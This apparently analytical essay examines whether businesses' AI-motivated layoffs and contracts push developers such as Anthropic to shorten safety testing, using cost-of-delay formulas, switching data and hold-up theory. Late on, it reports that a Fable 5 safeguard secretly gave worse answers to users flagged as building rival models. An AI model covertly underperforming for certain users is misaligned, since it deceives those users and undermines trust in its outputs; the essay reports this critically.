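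Klarna overestimated what an assistant it already had could do, and its managers could have discovered this by testing it for longer on difficult cases. When the assistant disappointed them, they hired people to fix the problem, though a better model would also have helped. This weakens the second link of the chain, because a company that can rehire doesn't have to wait for the developer to release a better model.

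Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents, also attributed its staff cuts to the agents' current performance. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents were doing 30% to 50% of the work. If his estimate was right, the cut of about 44% roughly matched what the agents could already do. Later reports suggested that Salesforce had been too confident in the agents. A spokesperson said that many of the 4,000 support workers had moved to other jobs in the company.

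Hewlett Packard Enterprise cut 2,500 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, and agents had already replaced some staff in its finance department, according to Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*. Its finance chief, Marie Myers, told investors the aim was "a leaner, faster, and more competitive organization", which could also describe the aim of layoffs unrelated to AI.

The human-resources software company Workday said it cut 1,750 jobs, or 8.5% of its workforce, to free up money to invest in AI. A company that does this may be making a large bet on AI, but it doesn't necessarily expect AI to do the work of the people it dismisses.

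In these accounts, none of the four companies named a future model as its reason. Executives might avoid doing so even when it was true, because investors and staff would more readily accept cuts based on a working system than on one that hasn't arrived. Zuckerberg's clearest statement about Meta's expectations came from a recording of an internal meeting. Public announcements therefore probably understate how often companies bet on future models. They may also overstate how often AI contributed to the layoffs.

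### AI as an excuse for cutting costs

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that companies were not replacing workers with AI on any significant scale. It suspected that some were "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". Attributing layoffs to AI makes a company look modern, when admitting that it hired too many people would make it look badly managed. Deutsche Bank's analysts predicted that such "AI redundancy washing" would be common in 2026, and Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labor-data company Revelio Labs, called AI "a little bit of a front and an excuse". Green reports all three views.

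Job cuts are much more widespread than AI alone could explain. S&P Global found that 83% of the 1,200 large companies in one of its share indexes had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner, which found that 80% of companies had reduced their workforces but that the reductions had no correlation with higher returns. You would expect that result whether companies used AI as an excuse for unrelated layoffs or bet on AI and dismissed people before it was ready, so the survey doesn't show which happened.

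In public announcements, employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, about 4.5% of the total. They cited general market and economic conditions for around four times as many. The small share attributed to AI counts against both the claim that AI replaced many workers that year and the claim that employers often used it as an excuse for layoffs.

Meta's explanation supports the objection. Zuckerberg told employees that the company had two main costs, computing and people, and that the layoffs were unrelated to its AI-native teams or its plans for agents, according to Business Chief's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Analysts expected Meta's AI infrastructure to use up all its operating cash for 2026, so it needed to save money. But in the planning documents that Reuters saw, the May layoffs were the first wave of Project OT. And although companies have an incentive to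 exaggerate AI's role to investors, Zuckerberg had a reason to play it down, because he was speaking to employees who feared that agents would replace them.

Both motives could have applied at once. But whether customers put pressure on developers depends less on the motive than on whether the work still needs to be done. Suppose the insurer closes its claims office because the number of disputes has halved, and tells investors that AI made this possible. A late model does it no harm, because there is little work left for the model to do. If the insurer instead closes the office to save money while disputes keep arriving, it needs either a better model or new staff, even if nobody at the company believed in AI when it made the decision.

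So the objection rules out the first link for companies that had too many employees, but not for companies that cut too deeply for ordinary financial reasons and may come to depend on the next model by accident. The surveys mostly cover headcount and its causes, so the size of the two groups is unknown. Backlogs, rising incidents and falling customer satisfaction would be better signs that the work still needs doing. Meta had more incidents before its layoffs, and Klarna had unhappy customers after it cut jobs.

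### What can be undone

Companies' commitments are ranked below, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. They range from a hiring freeze, which a manager can lift with an email, to the loss of knowledge that nobody wrote down.

| Commitment | What it takes to undo | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Slower hiring | Start recruiting again | Several years without new trainees |
| Moving staff to other work | Move them back | They have left, or their old team no longer exists |
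| Multi-year contract | Pay what remains or negotiate an exit | A high minimum payment |
| Layoffs | Recruit and train replacements | Severance already paid; a damaged reputation as an employer |
| Redesigned processes | Rebuild teams, management and software | Other departments have adapted to the new process |
| Lost know-how | Learn it again through experience | The people who had it work elsewhere |

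A freeze on hiring beginners becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. According to Green, the share of software development jobs that required three years of experience or less fell from 43% to 28% between 2018 and 2024. A company that stops hiring beginners can later recruit programmers with three years of experience, but they won't have spent those years learning its systems. The company may not notice this gap until its senior staff begin to leave.

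Layoffs cost money immediately. Workday expected to pay $230 million to $270 million in severance and restructuring costs, or about $131,000 to $154,000 for each job it cut, though some of that may have gone on things other than severance. A company that later refills those jobs doesn't get the money back, and must also pay to recruit and train new people.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many companies have rehired. The research firm Forrester predicts that companies will reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, according to the market-intelligence company AlphaSense. Forrester also expects some of the new jobs to go to lower-paid workers abroad. Hiring abroad would make a company less dependent on the next model, because it would again have people to do the work, but the workers it dismissed would not get their jobs back. Hoque, Davenport and Scade, in *AI Transformation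 Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, write that early layoffs often failed to deliver the expected returns and led some employers to reverse course.

They also write that the layoffs exposed gaps in organizational knowledge and created a new need for people to oversee AI. These two problems make each other worse. An experienced claims handler may know which repair shops inflate their bills and which of its own rules the insurer never enforces. If the insurer dismisses her, it loses someone who could do the job and could tell whether a model was doing it properly. When Klarna returned to human support, it looked for remote workers with flexible schedules, including students and people in rural areas. These workers can answer customers' questions, but they have to learn what their predecessors knew.

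Layoffs may make the next model less valuable to the company that cut jobs. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analyzed millions of employees' reviews of their jobs, companies' financial results, and company announcements about AI and layoffs. They concluded that job cuts damage employees' attitudes toward AI, which are among the strongest predictors of how productive a company is when it uses AI. They also concluded that this harm cancels out any productivity gain managers expected. Such a company has less to lose from a delayed model than its managers think, but they may press for its release just as hard.

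Redesigned processes take a long time to build and can outlast the plan behind them. Tim Walsh, U.S. head of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, said in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) that companies need time to change how they have worked "for many, many years". Undoing the changes would presumably be slow too. Parts of Meta still use small AI-assisted teams after the second wave was cancelled, though Zuckerberg has said that Meta will cut back on how many people each manager oversees. A new process may be worth keeping anyway if it works with today's models.

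Most executives also seem prepared to wait for results. In a survey of 2,360 executives, companies planned to spend about 1.7% of their revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% the year before, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026), an article on an accountants' website. Only 6% of the executives said they would pull back if their current projects didn't pay off that year. A company can tolerate a disappointing year at that level of spending, as long as it still has the staff to do the work without AI.

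Contracts with developers are less binding than they might appear, even when they run longer than the usual year. The customer knows from the start that the most it can lose is what it has promised to pay, whereas it can't put a similar limit on the cost of losing its most experienced staff. A customer with a three-year contract can also keep using the current model if the next one is late. It is in serious trouble only if it has already dismissed the people who did the work that the current model can't do.

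## How customers' commitments reach the developer

An insurer that has closed its claims office has a strong interest in when the next model arrives. The developer shares that interest only if a delay harms it. If the model is late, the insurer might spend less, leave or complain, and investors might notice similar customers doing the same. Anthropic's prospectus, amended on November 2, 2026, makes it possible to estimate how large some of these effects could be.

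### Paying by use and paying by contract

Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended prospectus. A customer that pays by use can cut its spending overnight without canceling anything, and raise it as quickly when a better model comes out. The insurer might give today's model only simple claims and add the disputed ones once a model can settle them, so the developer earns nothing from the disputes until then.

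How much usage a developer loses by delaying a model depends on what customers do in the meantime. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models from different developers. He found that people took up Claude 3.7 Sonnet quickly after Anthropic released it in February 2025, while usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell and usage of rival models did not obviously change. If Anthropic had held the new model back, most of those users would probably have kept paying for the old one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, grew without visibly taking usage from other models, so Google would have lost more of its new sales by delaying than Anthropic would have.

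These case studies have no control group and don't identify customers who had bet on a future model. Such customers might behave more like Google's new users, because they have set aside work that no current model can do. Their commitments would then increase the sales a developer loses by delaying a release.

Customers who have promised to spend a fixed amount owe it even if the next model is late. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. The $13.8 billion is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Committed spending may be somewhat higher, since US accounting rules let companies exclude contracts of a year or less from this figure.

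Contracts delay the developer's loss until renewal. If one-year contracts expire evenly through the year, about 12% of them come up for renewal during a six-week delay. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long contracts so that they don't become dependent on one supplier. This is sensible for each buyer, but if most of them follow the advice, developers will have more revenue at risk whenever a model is late.

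### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, when customers leave, and voice, when they complain. Customers who leave hurt a firm without explaining what went wrong, while complaints explain the problem but are easy to ignore. Customers have the most influence when they can leave but prefer to complain first. Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. A developer that falls behind could lose its most demanding customers and hear mainly from those who don't mind waiting.

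Larger customers also have more voice with the developer. No customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together supplied about 25%, according to Sacra. In the third quarter their share was 21%, or an average of more than $50 million a week each. Anthropic's managers would surely listen to a complaint from one of them. The 11,900 or so customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, including those five, supplied 74% of revenue. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, and Anthropic would not miss a customer of that size.

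The largest customers may not have cut staff, either. In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* attributed about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue earlier that year to two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The companies behind these tools sell access to AI models inside their own products, and programmers can abandon a tool whose model is no longer the best. By building products around AI models, these companies have also bet on future ones. The most influential customers may therefore want early releases even if nobody cuts staff.

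Smaller companies can sometimes press a developer through a larger company. The consulting firm PwC includes Claude in its work for clients, so an insurer that redesigned its claims process with PwC could complain to PwC, which has a closer relationship with Anthropic.

The complaints and departures on record have mostly been about cost, refusals and competition from Anthropic's own products. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the food-waste company Mill, warned Axios that the danger of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra summarizes. Neither these customers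 nor those who complained about Fable's refusals were asking Anthropic to release its next model sooner.

But some customers that leave over quality do so because the developer's next model is late. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as each new release changes which model is best. A customer that moves its coding work to OpenAI because Astra is better may never complain that Anthropic's next model is late, but Anthropic still loses the revenue.

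### How investors add to the pressure

A customer's decision can affect a developer's valuation much more than its sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and by July its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, or about $15 of valuation for every dollar of yearly sales. If that ratio held, a customer that cut its spending by $1 million a year would lower the company's valuation by about $15 million.

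Investors care especially about existing customers. Before the prospectus came out, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed what investors would want to know, including how much usage customers had committed to by contract and whether those customers kept spending more. In June, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending 140% to 170% of what they had spent a year earlier. The figure in the prospectus was about 900%. Investors who expect similar growth to continue are counting on customers to give Anthropic's models much more work, including some that current models can't do.

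They also find out about customers' decisions quickly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published accounts at the time, so analysts used data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and a bill-payment service to many US businesses (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026). Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian publishes a monthly index of this data, and his *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported that business spending on AI rose by only 1.65% in October. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue became known. He thought it would have fallen further if traders hadn't already known the quarter was weak.

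However, Anthropic's shareholders will have little power to demand an earlier release. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company organized by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose a majority of the directors. In Hirschman's terms, outside investors will have exit but hardly any voice. They can still make delay expensive by selling their shares and driving down the price, since Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and may want to raise more money for computing.

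### Why commitment can weaken the customer

The safety claim assumes that a customer with more at stake puts more pressure on the developer. Economic theory also suggests the opposite. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described what economists now call the hold-up problem. When a company makes an investment that is worth more with its current partner than with any other, that partner can demand better terms for itself, and the company will accept them as long as they cost less than switching.

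In the earlier example, a year with a working model was worth $14 million more to the committed insurer than a year without one. If only one developer's model can settle the insurer's disputes, that developer could raise its yearly price by almost $14 million without losing the insurer. If a rival's model would be worth $11 million to the insurer, the developer could raise its price by only about $3 million. The rival protects the insurer from the larger increase, however much the insurer has sunk into the restructuring.

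Oliver Williamson, who developed the theory further, called the change in the buyer's position a "fundamental transformation". A buyer that could choose among several suppliers before it invested may have to deal with only one afterward. This affects release dates as well as prices, because an insurer that can't leave can't punish a developer for being late.

Customers who understand that they lose bargaining power once they commit should ask beforehand for a firm release date, guaranteed access to the next model or compensation for delay. Contracts signed before a restructuring would therefore be a better place to look for pressure on the developer than complaints made afterward.

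Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought that companies facing hold-up would often bring the supplier's work in-house. Cursor has done something like this, though few insurers could. Sacra reports that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so others can adapt it and run it on their own computers. Cursor may mainly have wanted to save money, but having its own model also makes it less dependent on Anthropic's next release.

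### What a week of delay costs

The developer's weekly cost of delay has three parts:

**cost of delay = sales forgone + (customers lost × value of each) + compensation owed**

Forgone sales are the revenue the new model would have added that week, minus the cost of the computing needed to serve it. The value of a lost customer is the profit the developer would have made from it until it came back, if it ever did. Compensation is usually zero, because a customer that pays by the token hasn't bought a future model and can't claim anything if it is late. However, discounts that a developer gives to keep customers waiting have the same effect, so they count as compensation.

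A hypothetical developer sells $1 billion a week and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing. A new model would raise sales by 5%, so each week of delay costs the developer $20 million in profit. It has 10,000 large customers that each pay $4 million a year, and it owes them no compensation for a delay. A customer that leaves stays away for two years, which costs the developer $3.2 million in profit.

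| Situation | Sales forgone, after computing costs | Customers lost per week | Loss from departures | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are locked in | $20 million | 0 | 0 | $20 million |
| Customers need the best model, and a rival has released one | $20 million | 100 | $320 million | $340 million |
| Customers need the best model, but all developers wait | $20 million | 0 | 0 | $20 million |

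Delaying a release costs the developer 17 times as much when customers can switch to a better model as when they are locked in. That multiple depends almost entirely on the assumption that 1% of large customers leave each week. If only 0.1% left each week, the delay would cost $52 million a week.

The insurer's commitment can raise or lower the sum. Closing its office makes the insurer a bigger future buyer, which increases the sales forgone. The expected loss from its departure also rises if it now depends on frontier models, but falls if it is locked in to one developer's tools. Whether a customer's bet would speed up a release therefore depends partly on whether the customer bet on AI in general or on one supplier.

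Lock-in also gives developers more reason to reach new customers first, because a customer that will find it hard to leave is worth more. The analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic needs to win business customers quickly and become so embedded in their work that switching would be almost impossible. If it succeeds, it will have less need to hurry later. A full estimate of the customers lost to delay would also include those that would have signed up if the model had been ready.

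When all developers delay their releases, customers have no better developer to switch to. Even if some do switch, each developer's gains and losses may cancel out. Hirschman observed that when competing firms have similar faults, they can swap dissatisfied customers, and none feels much pressure to improve. This is usually bad for customers, but here it would give developers time to test.

A joint delay by developers is hard to arrange. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Even an agreement among American companies might not be enough. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company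 Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked third on a widely used composite of capability tests. Moonshot's American competitors responded with rapid product releases.

Customers couldn't all have moved to Kimi K3, though. Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, adds that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, and that many distrust companies subject to Chinese data-access laws. A developer that delays a release will lose customers to a rival's good model only if they can get access to that model and find it acceptable.

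### How easily businesses switch

Studies of OpenRouter may make switching look easier than it is for most customers, because OpenRouter makes switching unusually simple and its customers are disproportionately young technology companies. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

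The same researchers also studied Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where customers are probably larger and more established. More than half of firms there used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several did over 90% of their work with one, which suggests they were mostly experimenting with the others. These figures are a limited measure of loyalty to a developer, because most of the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI and Azure didn't offer Anthropic's models at the time. A firm that used two models might still have depended on one developer.

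*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Yet Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Companies had mostly kept their first developer and added a second. A developer whose model is late may therefore keep nearly all its customers while their new work goes elsewhere. The loss would barely show up in canceled accounts, but investors would see slower growth.

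A small number of companies have a large influence on where new work goes. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reported that the typical company spent less than one six-hundredth as much per employee in July as the top 1% did. If those top companies divide their work between developers and send each new project to whichever has the best model, the loyalty of other customers will do little to reduce what a developer loses by delaying a release.

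Payments data from 2026 also suggests that businesses readily switch AI providers. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic had a 41% share among US businesses that paid through Ramp and OpenAI had 39%. By August, OpenAI was catching up again. The French technology site concluded that companies changed models easily because of performance, prices and rules on data. A developer that released late would fall behind on performance, but the other two reasons are unrelated to release dates.

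Price may be the biggest of them. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter usage going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Usage of these models still nearly tripled because the market grew so fast. One startup, Lindy, reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its work from Claude to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These customers chose cheaper and usually less capable models, so releasing a better model a month earlier wouldn't have kept them.

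Most work doesn't need the best model. When Demirer and colleagues ranked OpenRouter's usage by model capability, even the model at the 90th percentile scored only about 0.6 on their scale, while the best available scored above 0.7. Programming used the most capable models of any category, and translation used the least capable. Programming and other technical tasks made up more than 80% of Anthropic's usage on OpenRouter, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), so its customers are the ones most likely to notice a rival's better model.

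Aubakirova and colleagues also give developers a reason to fear releasing a model too late. They grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many were still using it later. About 40% of those who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, the month Anthropic released it, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started afterward. The researchers believe that users stay with the first model to solve a problem they have, and that a model can gain such users only while people consider it one of the best. If so, a developer that waits while a rival solves the insurer's disputes may lose the insurer for good.

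Another possible explanation is that people who rush to try a model on release are heavier users who would have stayed with it anyway. The study also tracked individual models, so it counted someone who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude as a loss even though Anthropic kept the customer.

AI agents may make it harder for businesses to switch developers. A company that runs agents has to connect them to its files and software, set their permissions and test how they behave, and it may have to repeat much of this work if it switches. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Fifty-two of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main system for coordinating agents, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest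 that OpenAI has more customers who would find it hard to leave. If so, Anthropic would lose more than OpenAI from releasing a model late, other things being equal.

### What safety measures cost Anthropic

Safety measures also reduce a developer's sales in ways unrelated to the release date. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing its rules more strictly would put that revenue, between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at risk. For comparison, Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that stronger safeguards can limit where it deploys its models or delay their release.

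Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to look like a normal business to investors, so the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

### The developer's own commitments

Developers have made irreversible bets of their own. The amended prospectus puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. According to Sacra's summary, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and about $447.5 billion before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Four quarters of sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in only $68 billion, so Anthropic needs to grow a great deal to meet these commitments.

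Anthropic owes the same amount on these bills whether its next model is early or late, so they don't directly increase the weekly cost of delay, but they do affect how long it can afford to wait. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to pay the coming year's commitments twice. It could survive a delay of several months, but a long period of slow growth would be much more dangerous.

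For now, a shortage of computing capacity may even make it cheaper for a developer to delay a release. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. A developer that struggles to serve its existing customers can't sell much more by releasing a popular model. Once the capacity it has ordered becomes available, it will need customers to use it, and each week without a new model will cost it more in lost sales.

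OpenAI appears to be under similar pressure. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's reported revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, nearly half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Customers' expectations are one reason these computing commitments are so large. In a 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic said its computing agreements would help it expand "at the pace our customers need". If a developer orders data centers because it expects companies like the insurer to hand over more work, it then needs those companies to do so on time. The customers' bets would affect its release decisions through its computing bills, even if no customer asked for a release date.

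But a developer can pay those bills with money from anyone. It can cut prices to encourage more use of current models, sell more consumer subscriptions or lease spare capacity to another company. The insurer needs a model that can settle disputed claims. After a delay, price cuts and sales drives would suggest the developer was mainly worried about filling its data centers, while giving its largest customers early access to the new model would suggest it was responding to their commitments.

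## How a developer weighs more testing against the cost of delay

For the hypothetical developer with $1 billion in weekly sales, six more weeks of testing would cost $120 million if its customers were locked in, and about $2 billion if they could move to a rival's better model. Whether the extra weeks are worth the money depends on how much harm they would prevent, and on how much of that harm the developer would have to pay for.

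### A simple model of testing time

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a developer would expect to lose L if it released a new AI model untested, through refunds, lawsuits, fines and departing customers. Testing reveals flaws, which staff then fix, so after t weeks the expected loss has fallen to

**L × e^(−kt)**

where k measures how quickly testing works. If k is 0.1, each week removes about a tenth of the loss that remains. Each week also costs the developer c in delay. The first week prevents the most harm and later weeks prevent less and less, so the developer does best to stop when a further week would prevent only as much as it costs. That happens at

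**t\* = (1/k) × ln(kL/c)**

provided that kL is greater than c. If it isn't, even the first week costs more than it saves, and a developer that cared only about money would release the model untested.

With k at 0.1, L at $1 billion and c at $10 million, the best testing time is 23.0 weeks. If the weekly cost of delay doubles to $20 million, the best testing time falls to 16.1 weeks.

Goel and Okumoto derived a rule of the same form for ordinary software around 1980. In their version, L is the number of faults in the program multiplied by the extra cost of fixing each one after release instead of before (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009, *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*). A company can add the cost of late delivery to its weekly cost of testing, and if the total is high enough, the best choice under the rule is to release without testing.

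When the developer stops testing, its remaining expected loss equals the cost of delay, c, divided by the speed of testing, k. Doubling the cost of delay therefore doubles that loss, from $100 million to $200 million. But if the developer also doubled the speed of its testing, it would need only 11.5 weeks to reduce the loss to $100 million. Impatient customers may therefore do little damage if they push a developer to build better tests.

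Poor tests have the opposite effect. If k were 0.01, the first week would prevent less than $10 million of harm, and the developer wouldn't test at all, even though the AI model would be just as dangerous. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar result in a model where the firm can also decide never to release. The firm either releases its technology now or tests it for one period and then decides. If it gives both periods equal weight, it doesn't use a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe technologies, and instead releases immediately or never. Releasing is attractive partly because it reveals whether the technology is safe, and the paper assumes that the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further damage. That assumption is more realistic for an AI model that misjudges insurance claims than for one that helps someone build a weapon.

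### How customers' commitments change the answer

For a given speed of testing, how long a developer tests depends only on the ratio of its loss from a bad release (L) to its cost of delay (c). Customers' commitments therefore shorten testing only if they raise c by a larger factor than they raise L.

| Situation | Cost of delay per week | Loss from an untested release | Best testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
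| Before customers commit | $10 million | $1 billion | 23.0 weeks |
| Commitments double only the cost of delay | $20 million | $1 billion | 16.1 weeks |
| Commitments double both | $20 million | $2 billion | 23.0 weeks |
| Commitments double the cost of delay and triple the loss | $20 million | $3 billion | 27.1 weeks |
| Customers can leave for a rival's better model | $340 million | $1 billion | None |

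The insurer that closed its claims office would lose as much from a year's delay in the model's release as from a year's withdrawal of the model. If it would leave the developer in either case, its commitment raises both the developer's cost of delay (c) and its loss from a withdrawal (L).

Lock-in lowers both the cost of delay and the cost of releasing a faulty model. A locked-in insurer can't leave over either problem, so the developer loses less by testing for longer but also has less reason to do it. In the last row of the table, one week of testing is worth its cost only if the developer expects to lose more than $3.4 billion from an untested release.

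A developer weighing the two fairly would count a dollar of expected harm the same as a dollar of lost sales. Managers may give the harm less weight, because lost sales appear in the next quarter's accounts, while nobody can point to an accident that testing prevented. If they do, customer commitments that doubled both the expected harm and the lost sales would still lead them to shorten testing.

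Research on ordinary software gives another reason to expect earlier releases as demand grows. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a larger market gives a company more reason to release a product with more bugs and fix them later, because a repair costs about the same to send to a million customers as to one. In an earlier version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) concluded that this could be good for customers, who get to use the product sooner. They found that a monopolist releases later than is best for society, and that when two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would.

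*Patching the Cloud* extends this research to companies that run the software themselves, as AI developers usually do. Such a company bears more of the cost of defects than one that hands its software over to customers. In this study, its best choice was to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them, although the formula implies that it should test for longer. Making a developer pay for more of the harm may not delay a release if the developer can make repairs afterward.

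### Do business customers pay for safety?

Businesses have good reasons to prefer a careful developer. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency might pay more for a model that makes this mistake less often.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model in which one AI developer supplies several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer can charge more for a safer AI model, but it may still invest too little because it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees, and its customers keep part of the benefit. This resembles the hold-up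 problem, except that the developer is now the one that has already spent its money.

So customers can make a developer more careful even if accidents don't directly harm the developer. But Tsoy considers only less serious errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

Customers also need to know which developer is careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that for markets to reward safety, companies and buyers must both have accurate information about it, and buyers must refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. A company that buys an AI model is in a similar position to an airline passenger, who can't inspect the software that helps fly the plane. If buyers wait to see which models cause accidents, they learn too late to prevent those accidents.

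*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic published in June 2026, concludes that the market pays only for visible safety. In February, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions and lost a $200 million Pentagon contract. The refusal was widely reported as a story about trust, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion that month to $965 billion in late May. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The essay reports no sign that anyone considered the lower scores when valuing the company.

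This comparison is weak evidence about customers. Investors set the valuation, and Anthropic's fast revenue growth could have led them to raise it even if they didn't care about the refusal. The Pentagon was also a customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions. SaferAI's grade was public, so if buyers ignored it, they may have thought it had little to do with how well Claude would do their work. It may be more accurate to say that customers reward safety when it protects them and they can see it.

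Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on June 9 is better evidence that visibility matters. Anthropic disclosed, deep in the model's 319-page documentation, a safeguard that made Fable give worse answers to users flagged as developing a rival's frontier model, without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours and objected. About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Outsiders could force the change only because Anthropic had written the safeguard down. It would have been harder for them to notice that a test had lasted four weeks instead of eight. Still, they were objecting to a secret restriction, which doesn't show that customers would pay for longer testing.

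It would be more useful to know what procurement teams ask for, but there is little evidence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines factsheets that AI vendors fill in about their products when they want to sell to local governments. According to the researchers' interview questions, some vendors struggled with parts of the form. A factsheet can inform a buyer better, but if nobody checks the answers, a vendor can improve them without improving the product. Hasty testing was not among businesses' main public complaints about Anthropic in 2026.

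Business customers therefore probably push developers to be careful about errors that the customers can detect in their own work. An insurer can run a new model on old disputes and reject it if it makes too many mistakes. The insurer has neither the means nor much reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

The formula leaves out the hospital's losses unless the hospital can make the developer pay for them. L includes only the developer's own losses, and the cost of delay doesn't include the hospital's either. More demand for the model can't correct this, because the hospital isn't the buyer.

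Suppose the flaws that would cost the developer $1 billion would also cost outsiders $9 billion, and that testing reduces both at the same rate. After 23.0 weeks of testing, outsiders can still expect $900 million of harm. If impatient customers double the cost of delay and the developer stops after 16.1 weeks, the expected harm to outsiders rises to $1.8 billion. Someone who counted everyone's harm, but only the original $10 million weekly cost of delay, would test for 46.1 weeks.

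However, society should also count the harm that delay does to customers. If each week without the model cost customers $20 million on top of the developer's $10 million, the best testing time for society would be 35.1 weeks. If it cost them $90 million, the best time would be 23.0 weeks, the same as the developer's own choice.

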